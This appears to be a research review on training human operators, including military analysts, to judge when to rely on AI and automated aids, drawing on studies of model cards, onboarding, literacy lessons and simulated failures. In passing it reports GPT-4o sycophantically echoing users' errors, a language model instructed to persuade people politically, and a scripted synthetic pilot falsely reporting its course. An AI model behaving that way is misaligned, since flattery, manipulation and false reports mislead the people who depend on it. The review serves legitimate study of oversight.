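Learning about a system beforehand can give operators a mental model for anticipating its mistakes, so they have less to work out during the mission. For example, an analyst who knows that a network often mistakes tankers for launchers in low sun can spend longer checking pictures taken at dawn and accept the network's labels on midday pictures more quickly.

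Lessons on how a system works can cover different kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of the algorithm explains how the system gets from input to output, for example that a drone always flies to the nearest unidentified target. Knowledge of strengths and weaknesses covers where the system does well or badly, for example that it has trouble with tankers when the sun is low. General knowledge of AI applies to whole classes of systems, for example that language models can state falsehoods fluently.

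An analyst who knows where a network's errors cluster can be more accurate than the network without being able to tell which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose the network is right 60% of the time in low sun, which affects a fifth of the pictures, and 97.5% of the time otherwise, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If the analyst, working alone, judges 75% of the low-sun pictures correctly, then ignoring the network in low sun and accepting it everywhere else raises accuracy to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 93%. But if the analyst is right only half the time in low sun, the same rule lowers accuracy to 88%. A general warning that networks make mistakes doesn't show which pictures to doubt, so unless it leads the analyst to check more carefully, it can only reduce acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike.

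### A search mission with an AI-controlled aircraft

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of preparing people for a simulated reconnaissance mission. The participant and a software agent each flew an aircraft, and they had four minutes to search a map together. They could identify a target as neutral or hostile from a safe distance. Hostile targets had weapons, and to identify a weapon an aircraft had to fly within its range and risk damage. Each aircraft started with ten health points, but the agent's was harder to damage. The participant could leave the agent in automatic mode, tell it what to look for and in which quarter of the map, or direct it to a particular point.

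The team earned 10 points for each target identified, 5 for each weapon, 70 for each health point left and 15 for each second left on the clock. Losing the participant's aircraft reduced the score by 400 points, and losing the agent's reduced it by 300.

The 60 participants formed three groups of 20. One group read a six-page description of the agent, covering how it planned its path and chose targets, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details. The researchers based this description on the model card, a short document that developers use to describe a machine-learning model. A second group practised with the agent for one round with nothing at stake. The control group learned only how to give the agent commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

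Bowers and colleagues recorded scores and commands, and paused the game every minute to ask where the aircraft were and how much health they had left. Afterwards they measured workload and trust with questionnaires, gave a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in particular situations, and interviewed each participant. They had made four predictions about how the readers and the people who practised would compare with the control group.

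| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher scores | No: 1,287 for readers and 1,295 after practice, against 1,275 for the control group |
| More orders to the agent to identify weapons | Yes, mostly in the first two rounds |
| A more accurate mental model | Unclear: 1.85 and 1.84 out of 3 on the quiz, against 1.50, not a significant difference |
| Lower workload | No: those who practised reported more effort and frustration than the others |

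Sending the agent to identify weapons was a good strategy because its aircraft was tougher. The control group also began doing this in later rounds, so familiarisation mainly helped people find the strategy sooner. The readers adopted it fastest, although eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

Many readers then left all the weapons to the agent. Players who did this typically scored about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. The agent could not identify every weapon in four minutes alone, so these players never earned the bonus for finishing early, which was worth 1,260 points to the fastest player. People who had practised were more willing to experiment, particularly with the automatic mode, which several others avoided because they did not understand it.

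Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made readers too cautious, which is true for anyone trying to get a top score. But 1,300 points is slightly more than any group's average, and many players who took the risk lost more through damage than they gained by finishing early. In a real mission, where losing a crew is far worse than losing a drone, the readers' strategy would often be the right one. The more worrying result is that the readers settled on this strategy so early that they stopped looking for a better one.

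In the interviews, 23 participants said it helped to know how the agent planned its path and chose targets, because they could then anticipate its moves. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, especially that it could withstand weapon fire. Most found the two formulas that set its priorities in automatic mode too complicated to use during play. Under one of these, the agent favoured a quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more unknown targets than any other. Only 45% of the readers correctly answered a quiz question about a quarter with six more, about the same as the people who had practised.

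Participants with experience of AI wanted more technical detail, but it probably would not have helped them. Those who had read about AI or practised it averaged 1.45 on the quiz, against 2.11 for the others. The trend was weak and the groups were small, but Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants relied on assumptions about AI software that did not fit this agent.

The study has limited relevance to opaque systems because the agent followed written rules simple enough to describe in six pages. The participants also coordinated with the agent and never had to decide whether a label it produced was right. They were students and staff at one university, aged 18 to 39, and 55 of the 60 played video games more than five hours a week or had in the past. People like that are used to learning a game by playing it, so reading may have helped them less than it would help a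 soldier. With 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in scores.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free experimentation. The National Academies also want formal instruction and simulated practice that includes unusual cases, but say finding effective methods will take considerable research.

### Teaching people where a system errs

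Developers who cannot write down a neural network's rules can still test it on thousands of cases and look for the kinds it gets wrong. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) automated the choice of examples for a short course, called onboarding. Their method assumes that people judge a new case by its likeness to cases they remember, and fall back on habit when they remember nothing similar. For each case in a test set, the algorithm determines whether a person should use the AI's answer or answer alone. It then finds the example, with a circle of similar cases around it, that would most reduce a simulated learner's errors, adds it to the course, and repeats the search. If the same choice is right for all the cases in each circle, and learners behave as assumed, the course achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the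 improvement possible with the best course of the same length.

The learner first answers each example, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, the learner sees two contrasting cases and a list of words typical of similar cases. Finally, the learner writes a rule for when to use the AI.

In the experiment, 50 online workers studied nine examples, then answered 15 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The workers averaged 58.2 on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had no teaching. But the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

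Only half of the taught group wrote accurate rules. Some of the others misjudged where the AI was reliable, writing for example that it was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. The 25 people with accurate rules averaged 62.8 and the other 25 averaged 53.5. This suggests that learning the right lesson helps, but people who can work out the rule may also be more careful readers. Even those with accurate rules did not always follow them.

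To spare learners this guesswork, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software find and write the rules. Their method, IntegrAI, works like this:

1. Volunteers do the task alone and with the AI. The researchers record their answers and note when they use the AI's, which reveals both people's ability and their habits.
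2. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm searches for a region of similar cases where a fixed rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would work better than people's present habits. It measures the gain as the number of errors people make there now minus the number they would make under the rule. The region has to fall within set limits on size, and the same choice has to be right for a large enough share of its cases. The algorithm adds the best region to a list and searches again.
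4. A language model reads captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and writes a description that separates them. Software then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model tries again. In one example, the first description was of highways at night. A busy city street fitted it too well, so the model added that the road had little traffic.
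5. The learner gets a lesson on each region. After judging one case with the AI's help, the learner finds out who was right, and then sees the description, the rule, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. Lessons that the learner got wrong come up again at the end.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people judged whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions for which the language model GPT-3.5 provided answers. Everyone first read a card like the model cards described above. For the road pictures, the card gave the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and showed that the AI was right on 90% of pictures with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

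| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, card only | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons, with the rules also on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Rules on screen, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Practice with feedback, no written rules | 80.4 | Not tested |

On the traffic-light task, people who took the lessons did significantly better than those who had only the card. They also did better than both the AI alone and people alone, one of the few cases of complementary performance. They used the AI's answer more often (25.5% versus 16.5% of the time) and decided faster. But it is less clear that the written rules caused the improvement. People who practised with feedback but had no written rules, on regions chosen by another method, scored 2.2 points lower, a difference that could be due to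 chance with about 50 people in each group.

The lessons did not help with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people knew far less than the AI, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often already included a statement of doubt. Similarly, knowing that the AI is weak in low sun is of little use to the analyst who is right only half the time in those conditions.

The results are also relevant to the National Academies' question of what to teach beforehand and what to put on the screen. Showing the rules during the task slowed people down and produced no significant gain in either experiment. On the exam questions, it may have done harm. This slightly favours teaching the rules beforehand.

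Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, put information about an AI's weaknesses on the screen and got mixed results. Each of their 225 participants did one of three tasks, either one of the two mentioned earlier, with fake hotel reviews or birds, or a new one with satellite images. Some worked without AI, some saw a mock AI's answers, and some also saw a sentence giving the AI's accuracy on a type of case whenever it did badly on that type. On the reviews and the birds, the people shown this sentence did significantly better than people without AI, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answers. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without AI, so it had little to add.

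Results for two species of woodpecker show how the descriptions could help. People could tell the species apart on their own, but they did worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. Their performance recovered when they also learned that the AI often confused the two species.

The hotel reviews are a more discouraging case. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and participants were shown this on screen. There were only two possible answers, so they could have been right on 80% of these reviews by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet they did no better on them than people without AI. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI. Participants' overall gain came mainly from accepting more of the AI's answers on the other reviews. It seems that operators who are given an accuracy figure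 also need to know how to act on it.

### Lessons about AI in general

A general lesson can make people's reliance worse. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other read only a short introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

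The students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, against 56% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. But they accepted only 63% of the right answers, against 81%, which was significant. By the earlier formula, these averages give a discrimination ratio of about 1.4 for the students who read the longer text and 2.3 for the other group. The longer text had made students more suspicious but no better at finding the errors. They still rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

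Puppart and Aru contrast this with two earlier studies in which short texts did help. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it named a particular weakness. A general call for distrust seems to help less. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that people tended to perform worse at classifying images when Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged them to be sceptical of an AI's advice.

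Lessons can also change how people use a chatbot without improving their decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then after discussing them with GPT-4o. People whose initial rankings were worse also got worse advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their mistakes. Everyone then watched a video about this tendency. One group also learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to keep their opinions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. In the second group, the chatbot became less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it repeated as many wrong items as before, and the final rankings were no more accurate.

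Longer lessons with practice look more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, starting from suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. They accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils.

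The pupils who attended the workshop also scored slightly higher, 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may already have differed in scientific ability. The workshop did not make pupils significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The researchers suggest it instead made them more likely to act when they noticed a problem. That would be a useful habit for an operator, but nobody knows how long it lasted.

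A brief warning can be enough when the danger is the same in every case. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a language model instructed to change their views. A warning that such models can be instructed to persuade, and may select their facts, reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI more broadly. Participants could protect themselves by resisting everything the model said, but an analyst cannot do that with a good targeting system, because most of its advice is right.

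### Which knowledge changes decisions?

Knowledge of a system's particular strengths and weaknesses has the best record of improving decisions. But operators must be able to recognise the cases a system handles poorly, which half of the learners in the Wikipedia experiment had not learned to do. They also need a better option than accepting the system's answer, such as their own judgment, a second image or a colleague with other evidence.

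Knowing the algorithm helps when the algorithm is simple enough for people to predict what the system will do. Players could use the fact that an aircraft would head for certain targets, but not the formula behind its priorities. For a neural network, knowing where its training data came from may be more useful than knowing how it calculates. According to the card for the traffic light experiment, the AI had learned from pictures of New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a driver in a country with different traffic lights would have reason to be careful.

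General knowledge of AI mostly changes how much advice people accept and how well informed they feel. The French workshop is a partial exception, but it included two hours of instruction and practice. How well informed people feel is also a poor guide to how they will decide. The Estonian students rated their lesson a success, and Clerc and colleagues found no correlation between pupils' answers to an AI questionnaire and their scores. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than others did. That study did not train anyone, so it does not show that lessons cause overconfidence. But it is a good reason to finish a course by testing soldiers on a mixture of right and wrong outputs rather than asking what they think they learned.

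## Does practising with a system's failures help?

Operators can also learn where a system fails by seeing its errors in practice, but the more accurate the system, the fewer errors they will see by chance. If each output independently has a probability *e* of being wrong, a trainee who sees *n* outputs has a probability of 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ of seeing at least one error. At an error rate of 2%, a trainee who sees 50 outputs has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

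| Error rate | Chance of seeing no error in 50 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

A National Academies presentation on trust in automation treats a failure rate of 0.1% as one that the typical user never encounters.

Even these figures are optimistic. A trainee who sees one error learns that the system can fail, but not where its failures cluster. If a network errs in 2% of cases, and a tenth of those errors involve tankers in low sun, a trainee needs 1,497 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one such error. Somebody also has to tell the trainee that the output was wrong. A short round of free practice, like the one Bowers and colleagues gave one of their groups, can do little to prepare people for rare errors.

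Instructors can insert failures into the exercise instead, but trainees may then learn the wrong error rate. Suppose a blurred outline appears in 60% of the pictures that a network labels wrongly and in 10% of those it labels correctly. In a course where the network is wrong 20% of the time, the label on a picture with a blurred outline has a 60% chance of being wrong. In the field, where the network is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is 11%. An analyst who rejects every label on a picture with a blurred outline raises accuracy from 80% to 84% in the course, but lowers it from 98% to 89.4% in the field.

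The damage is much smaller if the analyst learns to check such pictures rather than reject their labels. In the field, the analyst would then check about one picture in nine. Instructors can also tell trainees the real error rate and that the course contains extra errors.

### A diagnostic aid that sometimes fails

The best evidence on inserted failures comes from a series of experiments in Berlin with a simulator called AutoCAMS. The operator supervises a spacecraft's life support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits automatically. When something breaks, a decision support system raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis. The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, so the researchers can see which readings people checked. The operator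 also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave some of their 24 participants wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training, and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants still followed it, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). That is five people, too few to establish whether the training also reduced wrong decisions.

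The same researchers noticed that people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses did not monitor the spacecraft more closely when there was no alarm. They had become more careful about what the aid told them, but no more alert to faults it might have missed.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case with 23 engineering students. All had spent four hours learning to find faults by hand and were warned that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in the practice session. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Because the practice combined failures with feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

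During the 100-minute test, students who had practised with faults the aid missed looked at about 19 readings a minute when nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the first group failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the second. The difference had disappeared by the next missed fault, because the second group had now experienced a failure too. Without simulator practice, an air defence crew might learn the same lesson by shooting down a friendly aircraft.

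At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the rest.

*Misuse of automation* provides stronger evidence that experiencing a failure prevents errors of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students, all of whom had passed a test of finding faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid later gave every participant a wrong diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier failure followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

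| What people had met before | Failure in the test | Warning only | Warning and earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | First missed fault | 80% did not notice | 18% did not notice |
| Missed faults | Next missed fault | 22% did not notice | 18% did not notice |
| Missed faults | Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |
| A wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 20.4% followed it | 4.5% followed it |

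People's trust in the aid recovered over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it just as carefully. Over two hours, those who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. An instructor who relied on a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though the more thorough checking had lasted.

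These experiments hardly test the danger that trainees will learn a false error rate from practice. In the experiment with missed faults, the aid failed on two of 10 faults in practice and three of 14 in the test, so trainees who expected about one failure in five were right. Trainees could also check the aid easily and conclusively, because the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. But an analyst who calls up a second picture of a suspected launcher may find it just as ambiguous as the first.

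### Looking without noticing

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the 11 people who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those readings had shown, four of the five could not answer correctly. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, although the flow had been far too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

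An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 56 students produced the same pattern. Eighteen people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent much longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. They seem to have kept checking the readings after they had stopped thinking about what they saw.

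Instructors grading an exercise cannot assume that an analyst compared the two images just because the record shows that the analyst opened the second. They could ask trainees to state what the second image shows before accepting the label, although the Berlin researchers did not test that rule.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is more pessimistic than these results might suggest. It concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system. The experiments are consistent with the conclusion about training if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people out of 44 followed wrong advice even after encountering a failure. But the number fell from nine to two, and an armed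 force would want a reduction that large even if some errors remained.

### Flying with a synthetic pilot

The Berlin students worked alone, whereas military operators usually have to deal with a failure together. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. A navigator planned the route, a photographer took the pictures, and a pilot controlled the aircraft, and they communicated by text. The researchers told the two participants in each team that the pilot was a computer program, but it was actually a researcher in another room following a script.

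For each picture, the navigator had to send the pilot the target and any limits on speed or height. The pilot and photographer then agreed on the flight settings, and the photographer confirmed when the picture was good. If information came late, the whole team had to wait.

Johnson and colleagues designed the training by studying the three best and three worst teams in an earlier experiment. Good teams shared information in time to cope with broken equipment, and they kept trying when the pilot misunderstood them. The researchers therefore compared three kinds of training, with ten teams in each. All the teams saw about half an hour of slides and flew one 40-minute practice mission.

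| Training | What the participants met |
|---|---|
| Control | Instructions on their jobs and a guided practice mission |
| Coordination | Encouragement to share information, and a pilot who sent or requested missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 |
| Calibration | A warning that the pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes, and a practice mission in which it answered late and a researcher told them to send the message again |

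Each team then flew five missions, and failures began in the second. Some were equipment failures, such as a photographer losing flight data or being unable to send messages to the pilot. Others were failures of the synthetic pilot, which might keep asking for information it already had or fly at the wrong height. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy position while the pilot sent messages saying the drone was on course. The team could overcome that failure only by noticing the contradiction and reporting it through a separate channel.

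Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the pilot. Neither prediction came true. Coordination training made no difference to equipment failures, but teams that received it overcame significantly more failures of the pilot than the control teams did. They also photographed targets faster and volunteered more information relative to how often they had to ask for it.

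Calibration training did not significantly improve performance on any of these measures. After five missions, the teams that received it reported more trust in the pilot than the other teams, whose trust had fallen. The researchers regard this as a sign that the training had set realistic expectations. But the difference appeared only in answers to the single statement "I trusted the pilot", not in a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability and integrity. Continued trust after a series of failures is also weak evidence that people rely on a system appropriately, unless they also handle the failures better.

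The result was disappointing partly because participants had to rely on the pilot, since nobody else could fly the drone. An analyst who distrusts a label can look for other evidence, while these teams could only keep sending messages or give up. The calibration training also gave them very little practice with failure. They learned to repeat a message when a reply was slow, which is poor preparation for a pilot that misreports its course. The study suggests that a warning and one small malfunction are not enough, but it does not show that practising with failures is useless in a team.

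The coordination result is also tentative. With only ten teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect or found one by chance. In an earlier paper on the same three kinds of training, *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues), the extra volunteering of information seemed to fade over time. The later analysis found no significant fading, but its last measurement was on the same day as the training.

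### The Navy's programme after the *Vincennes*

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the US Navy started a programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in which it studied experienced crews. TADMUS focused more on the crews' own mistakes than on the failures of an automated adviser. Its researchers developed displays and training and tested them in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights.

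*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the problems that earlier tests had found. Even experienced officers confused one contact's number with another's, such as 7003 with 7033. They remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or the reverse. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the exercise, whatever new information came in, or judged the contact by old intelligence and what similar contacts had done.

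The researchers also analysed how officers reached their assessments. In 87% of cases, they matched what they saw to a pattern they knew. In 12%, they built a story to explain facts that fitted no familiar pattern. The displays supported both methods. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a plot replayed its height and distance over time, so that officers did not have to remember them.

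Another part of the display, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current judgment that a contact was a threat. It also listed the unknowns and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept that judgment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it was armed. An officer who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to look. Unlike most explanations, this display gave reasons to doubt the assessment and suggested what to check.

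Eight expert teams, each built around a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, worked through four exercises with many ambiguous contacts. Each team used only its ordinary displays in two exercises and had both the ordinary and new displays in the other two. With the new displays, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The officers were looking at the new displays in about two-thirds of the observations.

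Because the teams were experts and served as their own comparison, this is better evidence about naval officers than most experiments with students. But Morrison and colleagues could not measure the separate effect of each display, so the list of evidence for and against may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. They also tested an earlier version than the one they describe in detail. A crew that takes more defensive actions against real threats will not necessarily attack fewer airliners. The important measure for that risk is how often crews treat a harmless contact as hostile.

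The training taught crews to examine their own decisions. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, condensed about twelve and a half hours of TADMUS methods into a programme of five and a half:

1. Each officer spends two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making, with short scenarios that contain heavy workloads and ambiguous contacts.
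2. The team spends half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork, partly from a videotape.
3. The team fights a simulated battle while observers record specific examples of its behaviour.
4. An instructor replays the battle on the new displays, which show what was really happening, and pauses at the crucial moments. The team then works out what to do differently.
5. The team fights another battle, and the person playing the commanding officer leads the discussion afterwards.

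One moment for discussion is when an aircraft approaches from a nearby coast. The rules require the crew to confirm that it has left its own country's airspace before they warn it, but by then it may already be close enough to fire. Inexperienced crews often handle this badly. The replay lets them plan for it without having to decide in seconds. It also shows junior members what the commander sees, so they know what information to pass on.

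Johnston and colleagues report that TADMUS had demonstrated benefits from the training and from the displays separately. They planned to test the two together by comparing eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. Five more teams had already used the displays without the training. Since no teams would have the training alone, the experiment was better suited to showing that the whole package works than to identifying what the training adds. A force also needs a reliable measure of good decisions before it can tell whether a course improves them, and Johnston and colleagues had struggled to get observers to agree on how well a team was deciding. They rewrote the scoring form and trained the observers again.

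### Reviewing exercises with AI

The TADMUS replay is a form of after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. Operators of AI systems could benefit even more from such a review, because they often never learn which outputs were wrong. Software can record each output, what the operator opened before accepting it, and how long they looked. An instructor could then replay the wrong outputs alongside the correct ones. Based on the timing data from the Berlin experiments, the instructor could look, for example, for an operator who opened a contradictory reading but spent no extra time on it.

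Recent studies give reasons to practise with a system's failures, but they propose such training more often than they measure its effects. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues had medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a strong sense of influence did not reliably tell students whether the AI had helped or misled them. A case-by-case review could show them which it had done. Hayden and colleagues propose practice cases with AI followed by a teacher-led discussion, but they did not test whether this works.

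AI can also take part in training, as a simulated teammate or as a tutor that suggests answers. The synthetic pilot in coordination training is an encouraging example, because the people around it picked up its habit of sharing information early. But trainees can pick up bad habits in the same way. Vicente and colleagues (2025) call for introducing AI into training carefully and evaluating it continuously, because a biased system can harm trainees' learning. A beginner who learns to recognise launchers from a network's labels may learn its mistakes as facts, and will then be poor at catching that network's errors.

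That risk grows if the operator's corrections are also used to train the system. Operators who have absorbed the system's mistakes would leave them uncorrected, and the system would then be trained on those mistakes as if they were correct. The correct answers in a review should therefore come from a source independent of both the operator and the system, such as later ground inspection or analysts who have not seen the network's labels. Johnson and colleagues note that their synthetic pilot did not learn over time, so their results cannot show how people would adapt to one that did.

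### Failures the trainee has never met

The Berlin experiments found that practice with one kind of failure carries over poorly to another. This is partly good news, because it means people can distrust one function of a system without rejecting the rest. But an analyst who has practised with mislabelled vehicles will probably not search harder for vehicles that the network failed to mark, or notice that a target entry is seven years old.

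The early failure in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 20.4% to 4.5%. If operators have practised only half of the kinds of failure they really meet, weighted by how often each occurs, and practice does nothing for the others, a rough calculation suggests the overall share would fall only to about 12.5%.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. For a targeting system, that would mean at least missed objects, wrong labels, outdated database entries and false summaries from a language model. Such a list is practical for failures that testers have already found, but it will always be incomplete.

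Coordination training may help with failures a team has not practised. The trained teams had practised none of the pilot's failures, yet they handled them better than the control teams, probably because they were used to sending information without waiting for a request. This habit did not help when the equipment failed and the team needed a new route for its messages. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the trained teams had practised one routine well but had no experience of departing from it. They cite earlier research in which all-human teams became better at coping with new conditions after trainers disrupted their usual way of working. They recommend combining these methods, which nobody had yet done for teams with a synthetic member.

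Real failures may also be hard to recognise even when operators know the remedy. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) give the example of MCAS, the flight control software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX. Pilots had a checklist for a similar fault, but the faulty instruments that triggered MCAS also set off many alarms, and the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when the software acted. Trainees who face one failure at a time practise an easier task. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators are there to handle what designers did not foresee, so researchers should study which training helps with unforeseen failures.

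Armed forces could test whether practice with some failures helps trainees catch others by leaving one kind of failure out of the training and including it in the final test. Trainees who catch it have probably learned to compare the system's output with other evidence, rather than only to recognise the faults they practised. That skill is more useful when an enemy is looking for ways to deceive the system.

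## Are trained professionals better at judging AI advice?

Trained professionals differ in two easily confused ways from the students and paid volunteers in most experiments. They know their subject, so they can sometimes see that a recommendation is wrong. Some have also learned about AI, which may help them recognize when to check a recommendation more carefully. Armed forces need to know which kind of knowledge matters more, because a course on AI takes days, while gaining experience in reading images takes years.

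### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public. It gives reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand too many decisions to a machine, while cadets who study decision making and AI might handle AI advice better than civilians of their age.

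The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course, and took the survey in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison includes only those aged 25 or younger who had attended university, to match the cadets.

Both groups had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. Something obscured part of the aircraft, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be missing altogether. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, and could then keep or change their answer.

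The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. It either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and its advice was either right or wrong. That makes eight conditions, which the survey assigned at random. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues then sorted the results like this:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
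|---|---|---|
| Participant switched to the adviser's answer | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant did not switch | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants could check the answer against the guide in those rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, a significant difference. These rates are out of 516 and 1,592 rounds, about as many as there would be if every easy round with an AI adviser were counted, whether the advice was right or wrong. If so, the chance of following wrong advice when it was given should be about twice as high, because only half the advice was wrong. Their regression on only the rounds with wrong advice does give 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. By either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often.

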